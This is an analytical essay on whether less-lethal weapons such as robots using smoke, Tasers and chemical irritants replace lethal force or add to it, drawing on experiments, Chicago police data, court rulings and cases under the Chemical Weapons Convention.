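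The main findings about smoke hold after the correction. The p-value for adding smoke to lights and siren rises to 0.021, and the p-value for the best robot compared with no robot is still only 0.001. The broader claim that any robot reduces the number of victims becomes doubtful, since its p-value rises from 0.008 to 0.057. The evidence that the aggressive approach works better than the passive one is even weaker. When both used smoke, the aggressive approach reduced victims by 24%, but the correction raised the p-value from 0.094 to 0.469.

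The paper is also inconsistent about the group without a robot, describing it in one place as coming from a previous study and in another as part of this one. If those 30 men took part earlier, they were not randomly assigned to that group, and differences in recruitment could explain some of the 46.6% difference. For example, the researchers doubled the pay from $15 to $30 an hour during recruitment, which may have attracted different people. Comparisons among the robot groups are more reliable because the researchers assigned those men at random. In these groups, there were 41.3% fewer victims when the aggressive robot used lights, siren and smoke than when it did not.

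It is harder to know how far these results apply to a real attack. An earlier study by the same researchers found that role-players resembled actual school shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims. But the simulated robots had no faulty sensors or delays, and the gunman had no chance to learn how they behaved. The researchers also did not measure whether smoke would slow students trying to escape.

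The robot carried no weapon, so the experiment only indirectly supports the case for the pepper-spray drones that companies have developed for schools. The result makes it more plausible that a machine could slow a gunman until police arrive, but it doesn't show whether pepper spray would do this better than smoke. A drone would have to spray a moving man in the face, and in a closed corridor the spray could also incapacitate students. The result is arguably more useful to people who want unarmed school robots, since smoke alone accounted for most of the reduction.

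The experiment also shows how few changes could turn such a robot into an autonomous weapon. The simulated robot chose its route to the gunman without an operator's approval. If someone replaced the smoke with pepper spray and let the same software release it at him, the robot would use force on a person it had selected.

### Surveys and the word "non-lethal"

Neither experiment tests whether the less-lethal label makes armed machines easier to adopt, but an inexpensive survey experiment could. Researchers would describe the same robot to all participants, with the same weapon and stated risk of death, but call it "non-lethal" for a randomly chosen half. They would then ask members of the public whether their city should buy it, and police officers when they would use it. A limited search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist.

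*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, who rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses (analysing satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and jamming enemy communications with drones) above the three lethal ones. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, although its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The questions did not contain the word "non-lethal", and none of the non-lethal uses involves force against a person, so people who approve of them might still object to a robot with a Taser.

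The survey is relevant to the move from human to software control because full autonomy reduced support much more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. If people react to less-lethal force as they do to non-lethal uses, a mild weapon would make autonomy easier to accept, as critics of less-lethal machines expect. That assumption is highly uncertain, because jamming a radio is very different from shocking a person.

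Other surveys show that descriptions can change support for autonomous weapons. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public-attitude research, reports an American experiment from 2015. Support was 41% when researchers described the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61% when they described them as more effective and as protection for American soldiers. These descriptions made different claims about what the weapons do, whereas a label changes only the name. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* adds that most such experiments have used American respondents and that many have involved "terrorist" targets, which may have raised approval.

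Psychologists at Old Dominion University in Virginia have studied how people react to armed robots. *ODU Researcher Explores our Trust of Robots* (Cawley, 2018) describes their work for the US Air Force with American, Chinese and Japanese participants. The robot "peacekeepers" varied in appearance, in the orders they gave and in their weapons, which included a rifle, a baton, a Taser and pepper spray. In early results, most of the variables affected whether people obeyed the robot and how much they trusted it. People who obey a robot with a Taser may still not want the police to own one.

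### What random assignment can and cannot settle

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the rise in force in London came from a violent year or a change in how police recorded force, since either would have affected all the shifts. But the officers who carried Tasers rarely worked the control shifts, so random assignment cannot separate the effect of the Tasers from the effect of those officers. In the robot study, random assignment gives good evidence that smoke protected simulated people, but no evidence about pepper spray, because the study did not test it.

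Neither experiment could have shown a less-lethal weapon replacing a gun. *The compounding effect*, a study of police use of force in different neighbourhoods, counts 11 firearm discharges by police in England and Wales in 2022/23, so a trial in the Square Mile would probably include none. Even a trial that gave Tasers to a random half of all officers in both countries would have to run for about nine years to have an 80% chance of detecting that Tasers had halved police shootings.

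Trainers can stage these rare events instead. In a randomized American training exercise, officers with Tasers fired their guns less often than officers without them when a suspect's resistance was potentially lethal. They also used pepper spray and batons less against aggressive suspects. These results support the substitution claim, although officers may act differently when they know that nobody will die. Researchers studying real shootings have had to use police records, including those from Chicago, where the department issued Tasers to patrol officers in 2010.

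Experiments are even less likely to show whether less-lethal machines lead to lethal ones. No city council will let researchers decide at random whether it buys a Taser drone, and any move from that drone to one with a gun could take years and depend on local crimes and elections. The evidence has to come from what police departments, companies and governments have done.

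## Police records: whether Tasers replace guns or add to force

Until March 2010, the Chicago Police Department issued Tasers only to sergeants and field training officers. It then gave about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every patrol car. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, studied the effect of this change using the department's force reports from 2005 to 2015, which cover 36,112 incidents, 733 of them involving a firearm. Earlier studies had far fewer firearm incidents. The Washington State Patrol, for example, recorded only 13 uses of firearms in the three years around its adoption of Tasers, too few to show whether Tasers had replaced any.

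### How a difference-in-differences comparison works

If patrol officers used more force after March 2010, the cause might be the Tasers, a rise in crime or a change in reporting habits. A difference-in-differences comparison needs a second group that went through the same changes in the city but not the change in policy. Researchers subtract the second group's change in use of force from the patrol officers' change. In Chicago the second group was the sergeants (including the field training officers), who had Tasers throughout.

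Patrol officers reported 2.59 incidents of force per 100 officers a month before the change and 3.12 in the two and a half years after it. Sergeants went from 1.62 to 1.87. The estimated effect of the Tasers is therefore

(3.12 − 2.59) − (1.87 − 1.62) = 0.53 − 0.25 = 0.28.

That is an increase of just over 10% on the patrol officers' earlier rate. Without the sergeants it would have looked like 20%.

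The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new Tasers the patrol officers' figures would have changed by the same amount as the sergeants'. Researchers can't test this directly for the years after 2010, but they can check whether the two groups' figures moved together before then. Ba and Grogger tested 13 outcomes, and only one, Taser use, clearly departed from parallel trends. When they measured changes as percentages instead of absolute numbers, 7 of the 13 failed the test, so they preferred absolute numbers.

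Before 2010, a patrol officer who wanted a Taser could call a sergeant to bring one. These calls would have raised the sergeants' Taser use and perhaps lowered their use of other weapons, so the main results count only incidents that sergeants handled without patrol officers.

### Chicago before and after retraining

| Incidents per 100 officers a month | Before March 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to 2015 |
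|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Sergeants, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Sergeants, firearm | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

In the first period, Tasers mostly added to other force rather than replacing it. Patrol officers' use of minor force, such as holds, and intermediate force, such as pepper spray, fell somewhat, but both falls were only marginally significant. Their use of blows, batons and guns did not fall significantly. Total force rose, as it did in the London trial, but this rise was also only marginally significant.

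In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and required officers to qualify again. By then Axon, the Taser's maker, had added health risks and officers' legal liability to its training. Patrol officers' Taser use fell by half. Ba and Grogger estimate that in this period Tasers replaced both milder and harsher force, though not guns, and reduced total force by about 14%. They conclude that training appears to matter.

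The estimated 14% fall is less reliable than it looks. Patrol officers used about as much force after the retraining as before 2010. The estimate is negative because sergeants, who had also been retrained, used more. Between the second and third periods, the sergeants' Taser use fell by 0.29 incidents per 100 officers a month, while their use of other intermediate force rose by the same amount. About two-thirds of the estimated fall in patrol officers' intermediate force comes from changes among the sergeants. If the retraining led sergeants to use more pepper spray again, their figures are a poor guide to what patrol officers would have done without Tasers.

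The benefit to officers is clearer. An officer was injured in 32% of patrol officers' force incidents before 2010 and in 25% afterwards. Total officer injuries also fell, and the drop was significant after the retraining. Civilian injuries did not change significantly in either period.

Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, again found a large increase in Taser use and no decrease in the use of firearms. But police use guns so rarely that the estimates are imprecise. The standard errors in the 2018 paper imply that in the first period Tasers could have reduced gun incidents by at most about 0.008 per 100 officers a month, or a sixth of the earlier rate. After the retraining, the range is about as wide but lower, from a fall of more than three-quarters to a rise of about a quarter. The later figures are therefore consistent with Tasers having replaced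 anywhere from none to most of the gun use.

In the American training exercise described earlier, Tasers replaced guns for some officers. Of the 32 officers without Tasers, 17 fired their guns at a potentially lethal suspect, compared with 7 of the 32 who had them. On the street, few Taser uses involve such a suspect. Chicago's rules allow officers to use Tasers on anyone who actively resists, and most people who resist arrest are unlikely to be shot.

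### What happened when courts restricted Tasers

Researchers have also studied the opposite change, in which judges told officers to use Tasers less. The best-known ruling concerns Ronald Armstrong, who had bipolar disorder and paranoid schizophrenia. In April 2011 he had been off his medication for five days and was poking holes in his leg "to let the air out" (Farb, 2016, *Court Holds That Officers Used Excessive Force Under Fourth Amendment*). His sister took him to a hospital in Pinehurst, North Carolina, but he left. A doctor then signed papers to commit him as a danger to himself, though not to others (Welty, *Fourth Circuit Issues a Major Opinion on the Use of Tasers*). Three officers found him outside, and one used a Taser on him when he resisted. When they turned him over, his skin was blue and he was not breathing, and he died.

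In *Armstrong v. Village of Pinehurst* (2016), the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas held that police officers had used excessive force with a Taser. Police in those states may use a Taser only when there is an immediate danger, not merely because someone resists or runs away. According to South Carolina Law Review, the Taser must also be reasonably likely to remove the danger. The officers did not have to pay damages because earlier rulings had not made the rule clear enough.

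Police responded quickly to the ruling. The National Institute of Justice's *Conducted Energy Devices* (2019) reports that in 2016 Taser use fell by 95% in Norfolk, 60% in Greensboro and 47% in Baltimore. Before the ruling, Baltimore had let officers use Tasers on people who simply refused to comply, if talking to them had failed.

*Evaluating the 4th Circuit’s decision to limit officer use of Tasers* (Boehme, Martin and Kaminski, 2022) used an interrupted time series, which checks whether monthly figures departed from their earlier trend after the ruling. Officers fired and threatened to fire Tasers less often after the ruling, but they threatened people with guns more often. Injuries to suspects fell, although many people had feared they would rise as officers turned to fists and batons. Officers fired their guns too rarely for the researchers to analyse shootings.

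A larger study, *A comparative interrupted time-series assessing the impact of the Armstrong decision* (Boehme, Kaminski and Leasure, 2022), did cover shootings. It found that police shootings rose in the five states after the ruling, while weekly shootings fell in comparable states outside the court's jurisdiction. A nationwide rise is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the result depends on which states count as comparable, and the fall in those states shows that shootings were changing for reasons other than *Armstrong*.

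*Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (Monroe, Hatz and Eck 2024, printed in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025) is the broadest study. It uses a difference-in-differences design across the federal appeals courts, comparing places where the case law on Tasers changed from one year to the next with places where it did not. Police shot and killed more people after courts became more restrictive about Tasers.

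This agrees with the *Armstrong* comparison, but the two are not independent, since *Armstrong* is probably one of the rulings behind the wider result. There are also only about a dozen regional appeals courts, and all the states under one court change their rules together, so the data contain far fewer separate tests than the number of states suggests. The rulings are also not random, because a restrictive decision usually follows a lawsuit over harsh policing, and violence between police and the public may already have been getting worse in the places where such lawsuits arise.

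The studies also do not establish how restricting Tasers would lead to shootings. *Armstrong* still allows Tasers against people who pose an immediate danger, whom officers might otherwise shoot. The restriction may prevent officers from using a Taser early on a man who is only struggling, which could end the encounter before he reaches for a weapon. Officers may also hesitate to use Tasers even where the ruling permits them, because they fear a lawsuit. Looser rules would help in the first case, while clearer training on the existing rule might be enough in the second.

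### Whether both findings can be true

The finding that giving patrol officers Tasers did not reduce gun use in Chicago and the finding that restricting Tasers increased killings elsewhere can both be right. Chicago's patrol officers could already call a sergeant with a Taser before 2010, so the policy changed less than introducing Tasers for the first time would have. The Chicago figures also include shots that missed, while the court study counts only people who died. And the Chicago estimate after 2012 is too imprecise to rule out a real fall in shootings.

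Restricting Tasers may not reverse the effects of introducing them. Officers who have relied on Tasers for ten years may have had little practice at wrestling with suspects or waiting them out. If a court then bars them from using Tasers in most encounters, they may reach for a gun sooner than officers did before Tasers. The rise in threats with guns after *Armstrong* fits this explanation, though no study has tested it directly.

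Police leaders could use this finding to argue that restricting Tasers leads to more deaths. Critics could answer that restrictions have this effect because police adopted Tasers so widely, which would support the Electronic Frontier Foundation's view that a technology is much harder to take from police than to refuse at the start.

Police policies show a similar pattern to the court rulings. Ford School (2023) reviewed research on the scales that set how much force officers may use against each level of resistance. Departments that placed Tasers higher on the scale used them less, with no clear difference in how many suspects they injured. However, less restrictive scales were associated with fewer fatal shootings. The review describes this evidence as "not robust".

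Averages can also hide officers who behave in opposite ways. In Sierra-Arévalo's *Technological Innovation and Police Officers' Understanding and Use of Force*, officers credit the Taser with helping them avoid shootings that the law would have justified, especially of people with mental illness. The paper also links the Taser to excessive force by young, inexperienced officers who already escalate encounters unnecessarily. In a department with both kinds of officer, Tasers could prevent some shootings and increase force overall, with little change in total gun use.

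### Injuries per incident and injuries in total

Most research on Tasers concerns injuries, and most of it favours the weapon. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American police research organisation, compared seven agencies that had Tasers with six similar ones that did not. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Safety Outcomes for Use-of-Force Cases for Law Enforcement Agencies* (2016), the agencies with Tasers did better on six of nine safety measures, including injuries to officers, injuries to suspects and suspects' visits to emergency rooms. The two groups did not differ in the number of suspects who died.

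The largest American analysis of individual incidents, by MacDonald, Kaminski and Smith, covers 24,380 uses of force in 12 departments between 1998 and 2007. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 studies, lists that analysis's risk ratio for suspects as 0.35, meaning that suspects were 65% less likely to be injured when officers used a Taser than when they used other force. Comparing periods before and after departments adopted Tasers gives a smaller reduction, between 30% and 53%.

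These figures describe the risk of injury once police have used force, so they leave out any increase in how often police use it. Total injuries are the number of incidents multiplied by the share that injure someone, so they can rise even when that share falls.

Suppose a department uses force 1,000 times a year and injures 300 people, a rate of 30%. After it buys Tasers, its officers use force 1,300 times a year. The original 1,000 encounters still injure 300 people, and another 25 are hurt in the 300 extra encounters, which officers would previously have resolved by talking. The department could truthfully report that injuries per incident had fallen by a sixth, to 25%, even though the number of people injured had risen from 300 to 325.

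In Chicago's first Taser period, unadjusted figures show that injuries to civilians fell slightly, from 0.26 to 0.25 per incident, but rose from 0.68 to 0.78 a month per 100 patrol officers. When the change among sergeants, the comparison group, is subtracted, the rise is small enough to be due to chance. In Washington State, force incidents rose from 269 in the year before the state patrol adopted Tasers to 469 in the year after. They also rose sharply in Orlando. Neither place had a comparison group, so something other than Tasers may explain the increases.

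Injury rates also depend on whether a study counts the punctures made by the barbed Taser darts. One study that Ba and Grogger cite puts the injury rate from Tasers at 81% with punctures included and 32% without them. MacDonald and colleagues did not count punctures. Differences in definition probably explain part of the wide range in Nielsen and colleagues, where the share of people injured by a Taser runs from none to 76%.

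The effect of Tasers on injuries also depends on what they replace. Across the studies in that review, Tasers injured about 25% of the people they were used on, compared with 30% for batons, 43% for dogs and 59% for physical force, but 20% for pepper spray. In the better studies, the figures were 27% for Tasers and 6% for pepper spray. Petersen, Koper and colleagues (2024), in *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters*, found a similar gap between Tasers and pepper spray for severe injuries in 2,348 uses of less-lethal weapons by 17 agencies. When police used a Taser, 33% of people had an injury that did not need a hospital stay, and another 11% went to hospital or died. When police used pepper spray, 2% went to hospital or died. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between the officers, suspects and situations.

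Tasers made up 72% of the uses in that sample and chemical sprays 9%. A department that switches from batons and dogs to Tasers will probably injure fewer people, but one that switches from pepper spray to Tasers may seriously injure more.

There may also be a limit to how widely a department should issue Tasers. *Taser Devices* (Podratsky, 2022), an undergraduate thesis on 18 large departments, found that officer injuries from unarmed assaults fell by 38% when departments gave Tasers to selected officers. When departments gave them to all patrol officers, injuries rose again, enough to cancel the gain. In Chicago, however, officer injuries fell after patrol officers got Tasers. I trust the Chicago result more because it compares officers in the same city.

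### When a Taser fails

A Taser can replace a gun only if it works, and for the current to lock enough muscle, both darts must land in or very near the skin and at least a foot apart. The darts had to fly seven feet to spread that far on most older models, and nine feet on some newer ones. Police in New York and Fort Worth fire from closer than that about three-quarters of the time, according to WCBE's *Despite Widespread Use, Police Rate Tasers As Less Effective Than Believed*. A thick coat can also stop the darts. A Taser drone such as the one Axon has proposed would have to overcome the same problems of distance and clothing.

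Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said in 2015 that Tasers were 80 to 95% effective in the field. For *When Tasers Fail*, an investigation by the American public-radio newsroom APM Reports, Gilbert, Caputo and Hing (2019) obtained data from 12 large police departments. Officers' ratings of the weapon's effectiveness ranged from 55% in Indianapolis to just under 80% in El Paso. The cities cannot be ranked because their police departments count successes differently. If an officer fires three times and only the last shot works, Los Angeles records a success rate of 33% and New York records 100%. Axon objected that the data omit people who surrender at the sight of a Taser. Two of the departments recorded such cases, and including them made little difference.

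The reporters then reviewed nearly 3,000 fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2017. In 258 of them, about one in 12, a Taser had first failed to subdue the person. In 106 of those 258, the person became more aggressive after the Taser was used. *Fatal officer involved shootings following the use of TASER conducted energy weapons* (Williams, Reinhard and Oriola, 2022) reports 1,349 such deaths between 1985 and 2020. It also reports 14 incidents since 2004 in which suspects killed a total of 16 officers after a Taser failed.

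Many of the 258 deaths were failed attempts to substitute a Taser for a gun. The officer tried the Taser first, it did not work, and the officer then shot the person. The Taser did not necessarily cause these deaths, since the shooting might have happened anyway. The 106 cases are more troubling because the shock may have turned a tense encounter into a fight, although the person might have attacked without it.

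The death of Phil Grenon shows how hard it is to tell whether a Taser replaces a gun or adds to force. Grenon, a 76-year-old with paranoid delusions, met police at the door of his flat in Burlington, Vermont, in 2016 with a knife in each hand. An officer fired a Taser, which failed, and Grenon shut the door. The police tied it shut and spent almost four hours trying to reach him by phone. Then they went in and found him standing silently in the shower. Balls of chemical irritant made him cough once. The Taser failed again, and an officer shot him dead. The first use of the Taser, at the door, was plainly an alternative to a gun. But Grenon was a danger only to himself in the shower until the officers came in, and they might have kept waiting if they had not had a Taser to rely on.

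### Deaths after Taser use and the dispute over cause

The United States has no official count of people who die after police use a Taser on them. The most thorough unofficial count, by Reuters (2017), found 1,005 deaths through July 2017. Amnesty International had counted 700 by the end of 2016, although Reuters used stricter criteria. Much of the difference came from court files. MuckRock's *How Reuters used public information to build the most comprehensive database* explains that lawsuits revealed scores of deaths that no local news outlet had covered. A later investigation by the Associated Press and its partners, reported by PBS, documented about 1,000 deaths after police used force that is not supposed to kill. It covers restraint and other weapons as well as Tasers, so it does not update the Reuters figure.

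Coroners and medical examiners named the Taser as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of the 1,005 deaths that followed Taser use. Many people police shock have also taken drugs, have heart disease or have just been in a violent struggle, and pathologists often cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of the shock. The National Institute of Justice says there is no conclusive evidence that Tasers do lasting harm to people outside vulnerable groups when officers use them properly. But it accepts that repeated or long shocks, or darts in the chest, can contribute to a death. The reassuring laboratory studies mostly used healthy volunteers, and Taser manufacturers funded several of the studies.

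The review by Nielsen and colleagues includes only one study that compared sudden deaths before and after police adopted Tasers. It found a rate 6.4 times as high after adoption, and the reviewers gave it the lower of their two quality grades. Because the study had no comparison group of departments that had not adopted Tasers, its result should count for little against the comparison of matched agencies above, which found no difference in deaths.

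Even on the higher count, the risk per use is small. Ba and Grogger cite more than 2 million Taser discharges by 2017. With 2 million discharges, counting every death gives one per 2,000 discharges, and counting only the 153 gives one per 13,000. The true risk in the United States is probably higher, because the total may include discharges in other countries. If 300 of every 1,000 police shootings were fatal, as in the invented example at the start, Tasers that caused one death per 2,000 uses would save lives as long as more than one use in 600 replaced a shooting.

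Taser use by Chicago patrol officers rose by about half a use per 100 officers a month. If one in 600 of those uses replaced a shooting, gun incidents would fall by less than 0.001 per 100 officers a month, which is too small to detect when the standard error on the estimate is about 0.015. The study is good evidence that Tasers did not greatly change police gun use in Chicago, but it cannot show whether they saved more people than they killed.

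Williams and colleagues report that by November 2020 Axon was crediting Tasers with saving more than 245,000 lives in about 4.5 million uses, or one life in every 18 uses. They add that no independent data exist to check this. If the claim held in Chicago, and most of the people saved would otherwise have been shot by police, monthly gun incidents there should have fallen by about 0.03 per 100 officers after 2010, more than half the existing rate. The Chicago estimate for 2010 to 2012 rules out a fall even a third that large.

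The calculation of one use in 600 also rests on the assumption that a Taser never leads to a shooting. Over three years, police shot and killed 106 people who had become more aggressive after a shock, while coroners attributed 153 deaths to the Taser itself over decades. If the shock provoked even a fair share of those 106 confrontations, Tasers may kill more people by failing than by electric shock.

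## Chemical agents: the treaty exception and how it has been used

A Taser can replace a gun or add to the force police use. Tear gas can also assist lethal force, because it drives people out of cover, where soldiers can shoot or bomb them. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids armies to use tear gas in war. But its exception for law enforcement lets police use the same gas on crowds at home, and has also left room for far more dangerous chemicals.

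### What the convention bans and allows

Member states promise "not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". The treaty defines these agents as chemicals outside its lists of controlled substances that quickly cause "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects which disappear within a short time" (both passages quoted in Arms Control Law's *From irritant to tear-gas*).

The treaty allows police to use tear gas because of how it defines a chemical weapon. It counts any chemical that can cause death, permanent harm or "temporary incapacitation" as a toxic chemical, which includes tear gas. A toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless a state intends it for an allowed purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The allowed purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Police may therefore keep CS grenades that soldiers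 may not use against enemy troops.

The second "including" makes law enforcement a wider category than riot control. States must declare every chemical they hold for riot control to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, but they need not declare those they hold for other kinds of law enforcement. For these other kinds, the treaty rules out only the chemicals in Schedule 1, a list that includes nerve agents and mustard gas.

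*Lethal in Disguise 2* (2023), a report on crowd-control weapons, describes the concerns behind the ban on using tear gas in war. Gas reaches people who were not targeted, causes unnecessary suffering and may lead to escalation. Soldiers who see a cloud coming cannot tell whether it is CS or a nerve agent, and they may respond with the deadliest chemical they have. The negotiators also had the First World War in mind. French troops used tear gas in 1914, German artillery fired irritant shells in January 1915, and German troops released chlorine at Ypres that April. This sequence explains why many governments wanted no gas on the battlefield at all, although it does not prove that the use of irritants led to the use of chlorine.

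Tear gas is much less likely to cause escalation in policing than in war, because a crowd cannot retaliate with nerve gas. Governments also wanted to keep a weapon their police already used. The United States had long argued that the law of war did not cover tear gas, but it accepted a compromise that bans its use as a "method of warfare", a term the treaty does not define.

The United States has used that vagueness. When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it forbade the president to change Executive Order 11850 of 1975, according to Arms Control Law's *‘Tear-gas’: authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020). The order lets American troops use riot control agents defensively to save lives, such as against rioting prisoners or when attackers use civilians as a screen. Britain reads the treaty more strictly. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, a minister told Parliament that the ban "applies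 in any armed conflict", according to Hansard (2003). The same month, the American defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, complained that troops could legally shoot people they could not legally gas.

### Vietnam

In March 1965 reporters revealed that South Vietnamese troops were using American gas. Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended it as the kind of gas police use on rioters. He said it was for situations where fighters had mixed with civilians, and that the government did not expect to use it in ordinary combat. He was in effect claiming that gas would substitute for firing on fighters and civilians alike.

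Some early uses fitted it. In September 1965 a Marine battalion used tear gas to clear tunnels and bunkers where villagers were sheltering. Grenades, the usual method, would probably have killed many of them.

By early 1966, less than a year after Rusk publicly justified using the gas, his justification no longer described what the army did. American forces were combining the gas with heavy weapons. Helicopters dropped CS grenades on an area shortly before B-52s bombed it, to drive people out of the bunkers that protected them from bomb fragments. Troops also blew CS powder into tunnels with fans, fired it in artillery shells and scattered long-lasting versions over bunkers to keep them unusable.

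The United States bought roughly 15 million pounds of CS for the war, or nearly 7,000 tonnes. *Lethal in Disguise 2* puts the contents of a typical canister at 80 to 120 grams, so this was enough to fill almost 70 million canisters. That is too much to have been used only on crowds and mixed groups of fighters and civilians. Gas may still have saved lives on both sides when it led people to surrender. But nobody counted how many people left a bunker because of the gas and died outside it, and a casualty count would have recorded those deaths as caused by bombs or bullets.

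In 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that existing law banned such chemicals in international wars. The United States voted against, and the argument continued until the convention settled most of it.

### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 about 40 Chechen attackers, some wearing explosives, seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside. After three days Russian security forces released a gas into the building, stormed it and killed the attackers, many of whom were unconscious. The US State Department, quoted by Lokmat Times, puts the number of dead hostages at 129, roughly one in seven. Nearly all of them died after breathing the gas, and only a few had been shot.

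Russia disclosed only that the gas was based on fentanyl, an opioid. In 2012 British government chemists reported that samples from survivors contained carfentanil, a tranquilliser for large animals, and remifentanil, a surgical anaesthetic. Both drugs act on the brain and can stop a person breathing.

Such chemicals have a much smaller margin of safety than CS. Toxicologists measure exposure to a gas as its concentration multiplied by time. According to figures collected in *Lethal in Disguise 2*, CS incapacitates half of unprotected people at 4 to 20 milligram-minutes per cubic metre and kills half at 25,000 to 100,000, so the lethal exposure is at least 1,250 times the incapacitating one. An opioid that works fast enough to stop a man detonating a bomb has a far smaller margin, and nobody can give the same dose to hundreds of people of different ages sitting at different distances from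 the vents.

In *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the decision to use the gas because the threat to the hostages was real and, in its view, the gas was dangerous but left most people a good chance of surviving if the rescue went well. But the evacuation started late, medical teams were short of equipment and information, and unconscious people did not get treatment in time. The court held that Russia had violated the right to life by planning the rescue poorly, and also by failing to investigate properly.

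The gas could have saved hundreds of hostages, because it replaced a conventional assault in which the attackers might have blown up the hall. Relatives of the dead answered that the attackers had not set off their bombs, even though the gas worked slowly enough to let them. If the attackers never meant to detonate the bombs, the gas saved far fewer people. There is less doubt about its effect on the attackers, because it made them easier to shoot.

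### Closing the gap nineteen years later

In December 2021 the convention's members decided that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). Fifty-two states sponsored the decision, according to the OPCW (2021), and it passed by 85 votes to 10, with Russia among the opponents.

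The decision interprets the existing exception and adds no new ban. Police may hold only types of toxic chemicals that suit law enforcement, and members agreed that these aerosols do not. The OPCW's scientific advisers had cited their "very low safety margin", which they attributed to uneven spread, differences between people and the need for a rapid effect. The advisers also found that the chemicals do not meet the definition of a riot control agent, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation. A device designed to harm people with such an aerosol now counts as a chemical weapon.

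Russia had argued in 2018 that the treaty did not regulate this use at all. Its counter-proposal, which Dando (2020) summarises in slides, was to define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and then amend the treaty. The proposal had some merit, since the missing definitions caused the dispute. But a decision needs only two-thirds of the votes, while a single negative vote can block an amendment, so amending the treaty would have given Russia a veto.

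That voting rule allowed the members to close the gap, whereas the UN talks on autonomous weapons require consensus. Even so, the members acted only after more than 100 deaths and over a decade of lobbying, and their decision covers little beyond the method that had already killed people. It applies only to aerosols, does not restrict other permitted uses of the chemicals and does not require states to declare what they hold. The State Department has long worried that some countries use the law-enforcement exception to hide work on weapons. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* adds that the ten states that opposed the decision may not consider themselves bound by it.

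The Moscow theatre siege gives the gateway claim some support. The treaty's negotiators had riot police in mind, but a government could argue that their wording also covered an opioid gas. There is no evidence, though, that Russian commanders chose the gas because of the exception, or that they would not have used it otherwise.

### Tear gas dropped on crowds

Israeli forces began dropping tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza fence in March 2018. They also fired live ammunition at protesters, which killed 183 people at the demonstrations by the end of that year and wounded more than 6,000, according to a UN commission of inquiry. Israel disputed the commission's conclusions, saying that its soldiers faced violent attempts to break through the fence and fired live rounds only when milder means had failed.

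The drones did not end the shooting, but there might have been more of it without them. Researchers could investigate this by comparing similar protests with and without drones, but they would need Israeli records of each gas drop and each shot. The drones may also have added force, because their pilots can gas people beyond the range of a soldier's launcher. Those people are standing well back from the fence and are less likely to be a threat. Israel signed the Chemical Weapons Convention but never ratified it, so the treaty's ban on riot control agents in war would not have bound it even if the protests counted as part of an armed conflict.

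Police have since done the same elsewhere. In April 2022 an Israeli police drone dropped tear gas at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi, and some farmers flew kites to bring the drones down. Here the drones probably replaced canisters fired from the ground, since police used those too.

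India belongs to the convention, which does not stop its police from dropping gas from drones. The exception limits the type and quantity of a chemical and does not mention how police deliver it. A pilot controlled the drone in all these cases, but the exception would still apply if software chose where to drop the gas.

### Irritant grenades in Ukraine

Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with riot control agents or other toxic chemicals, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says soldiers needed medical attention in about 3,000 of the cases.

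Independent evidence exists for only a handful of them. In 2024 the OPCW still considered both sides' accusations "insufficiently substantiated", the Kyiv Independent reported. Ukraine then asked the OPCW to examine samples, and two laboratories tested each set separately. The results appear in two OPCW reports (OPCW, 2024; OPCW, 2025) and in its *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025).

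| Report | Origin of the samples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | A trench, after an attack in September 2024 | CS in a grenade and in the soil beside it |
| February 2025 | Dugouts at an observation post and a resting position | CS or related compounds in every grenade, and in soil and plants where grenades had lain |
| June 2025 | A drone shot down near Mariivka on 28 February 2025 | CS or related compounds in two grenades and in soil and plants nearby; very low levels of CS on the drone's frame |

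The June report has the best evidence on how the gas arrived. A Ukrainian border guard intercepted video from an approaching drone and recognised the power lines near the guard's own position. The head of the post ran outside and shot the drone down from about 30 metres away. It caught fire, and the men who put it out found two grenades beside the wreck. OPCW staff interviewed six people and checked the dates on photographs and messages. The traces of CS on the drone's frame fit this account but prove little alone, because smoke from the burning grenades could have left them there. A control sample of soil taken 15 metres away also contained a little CS.

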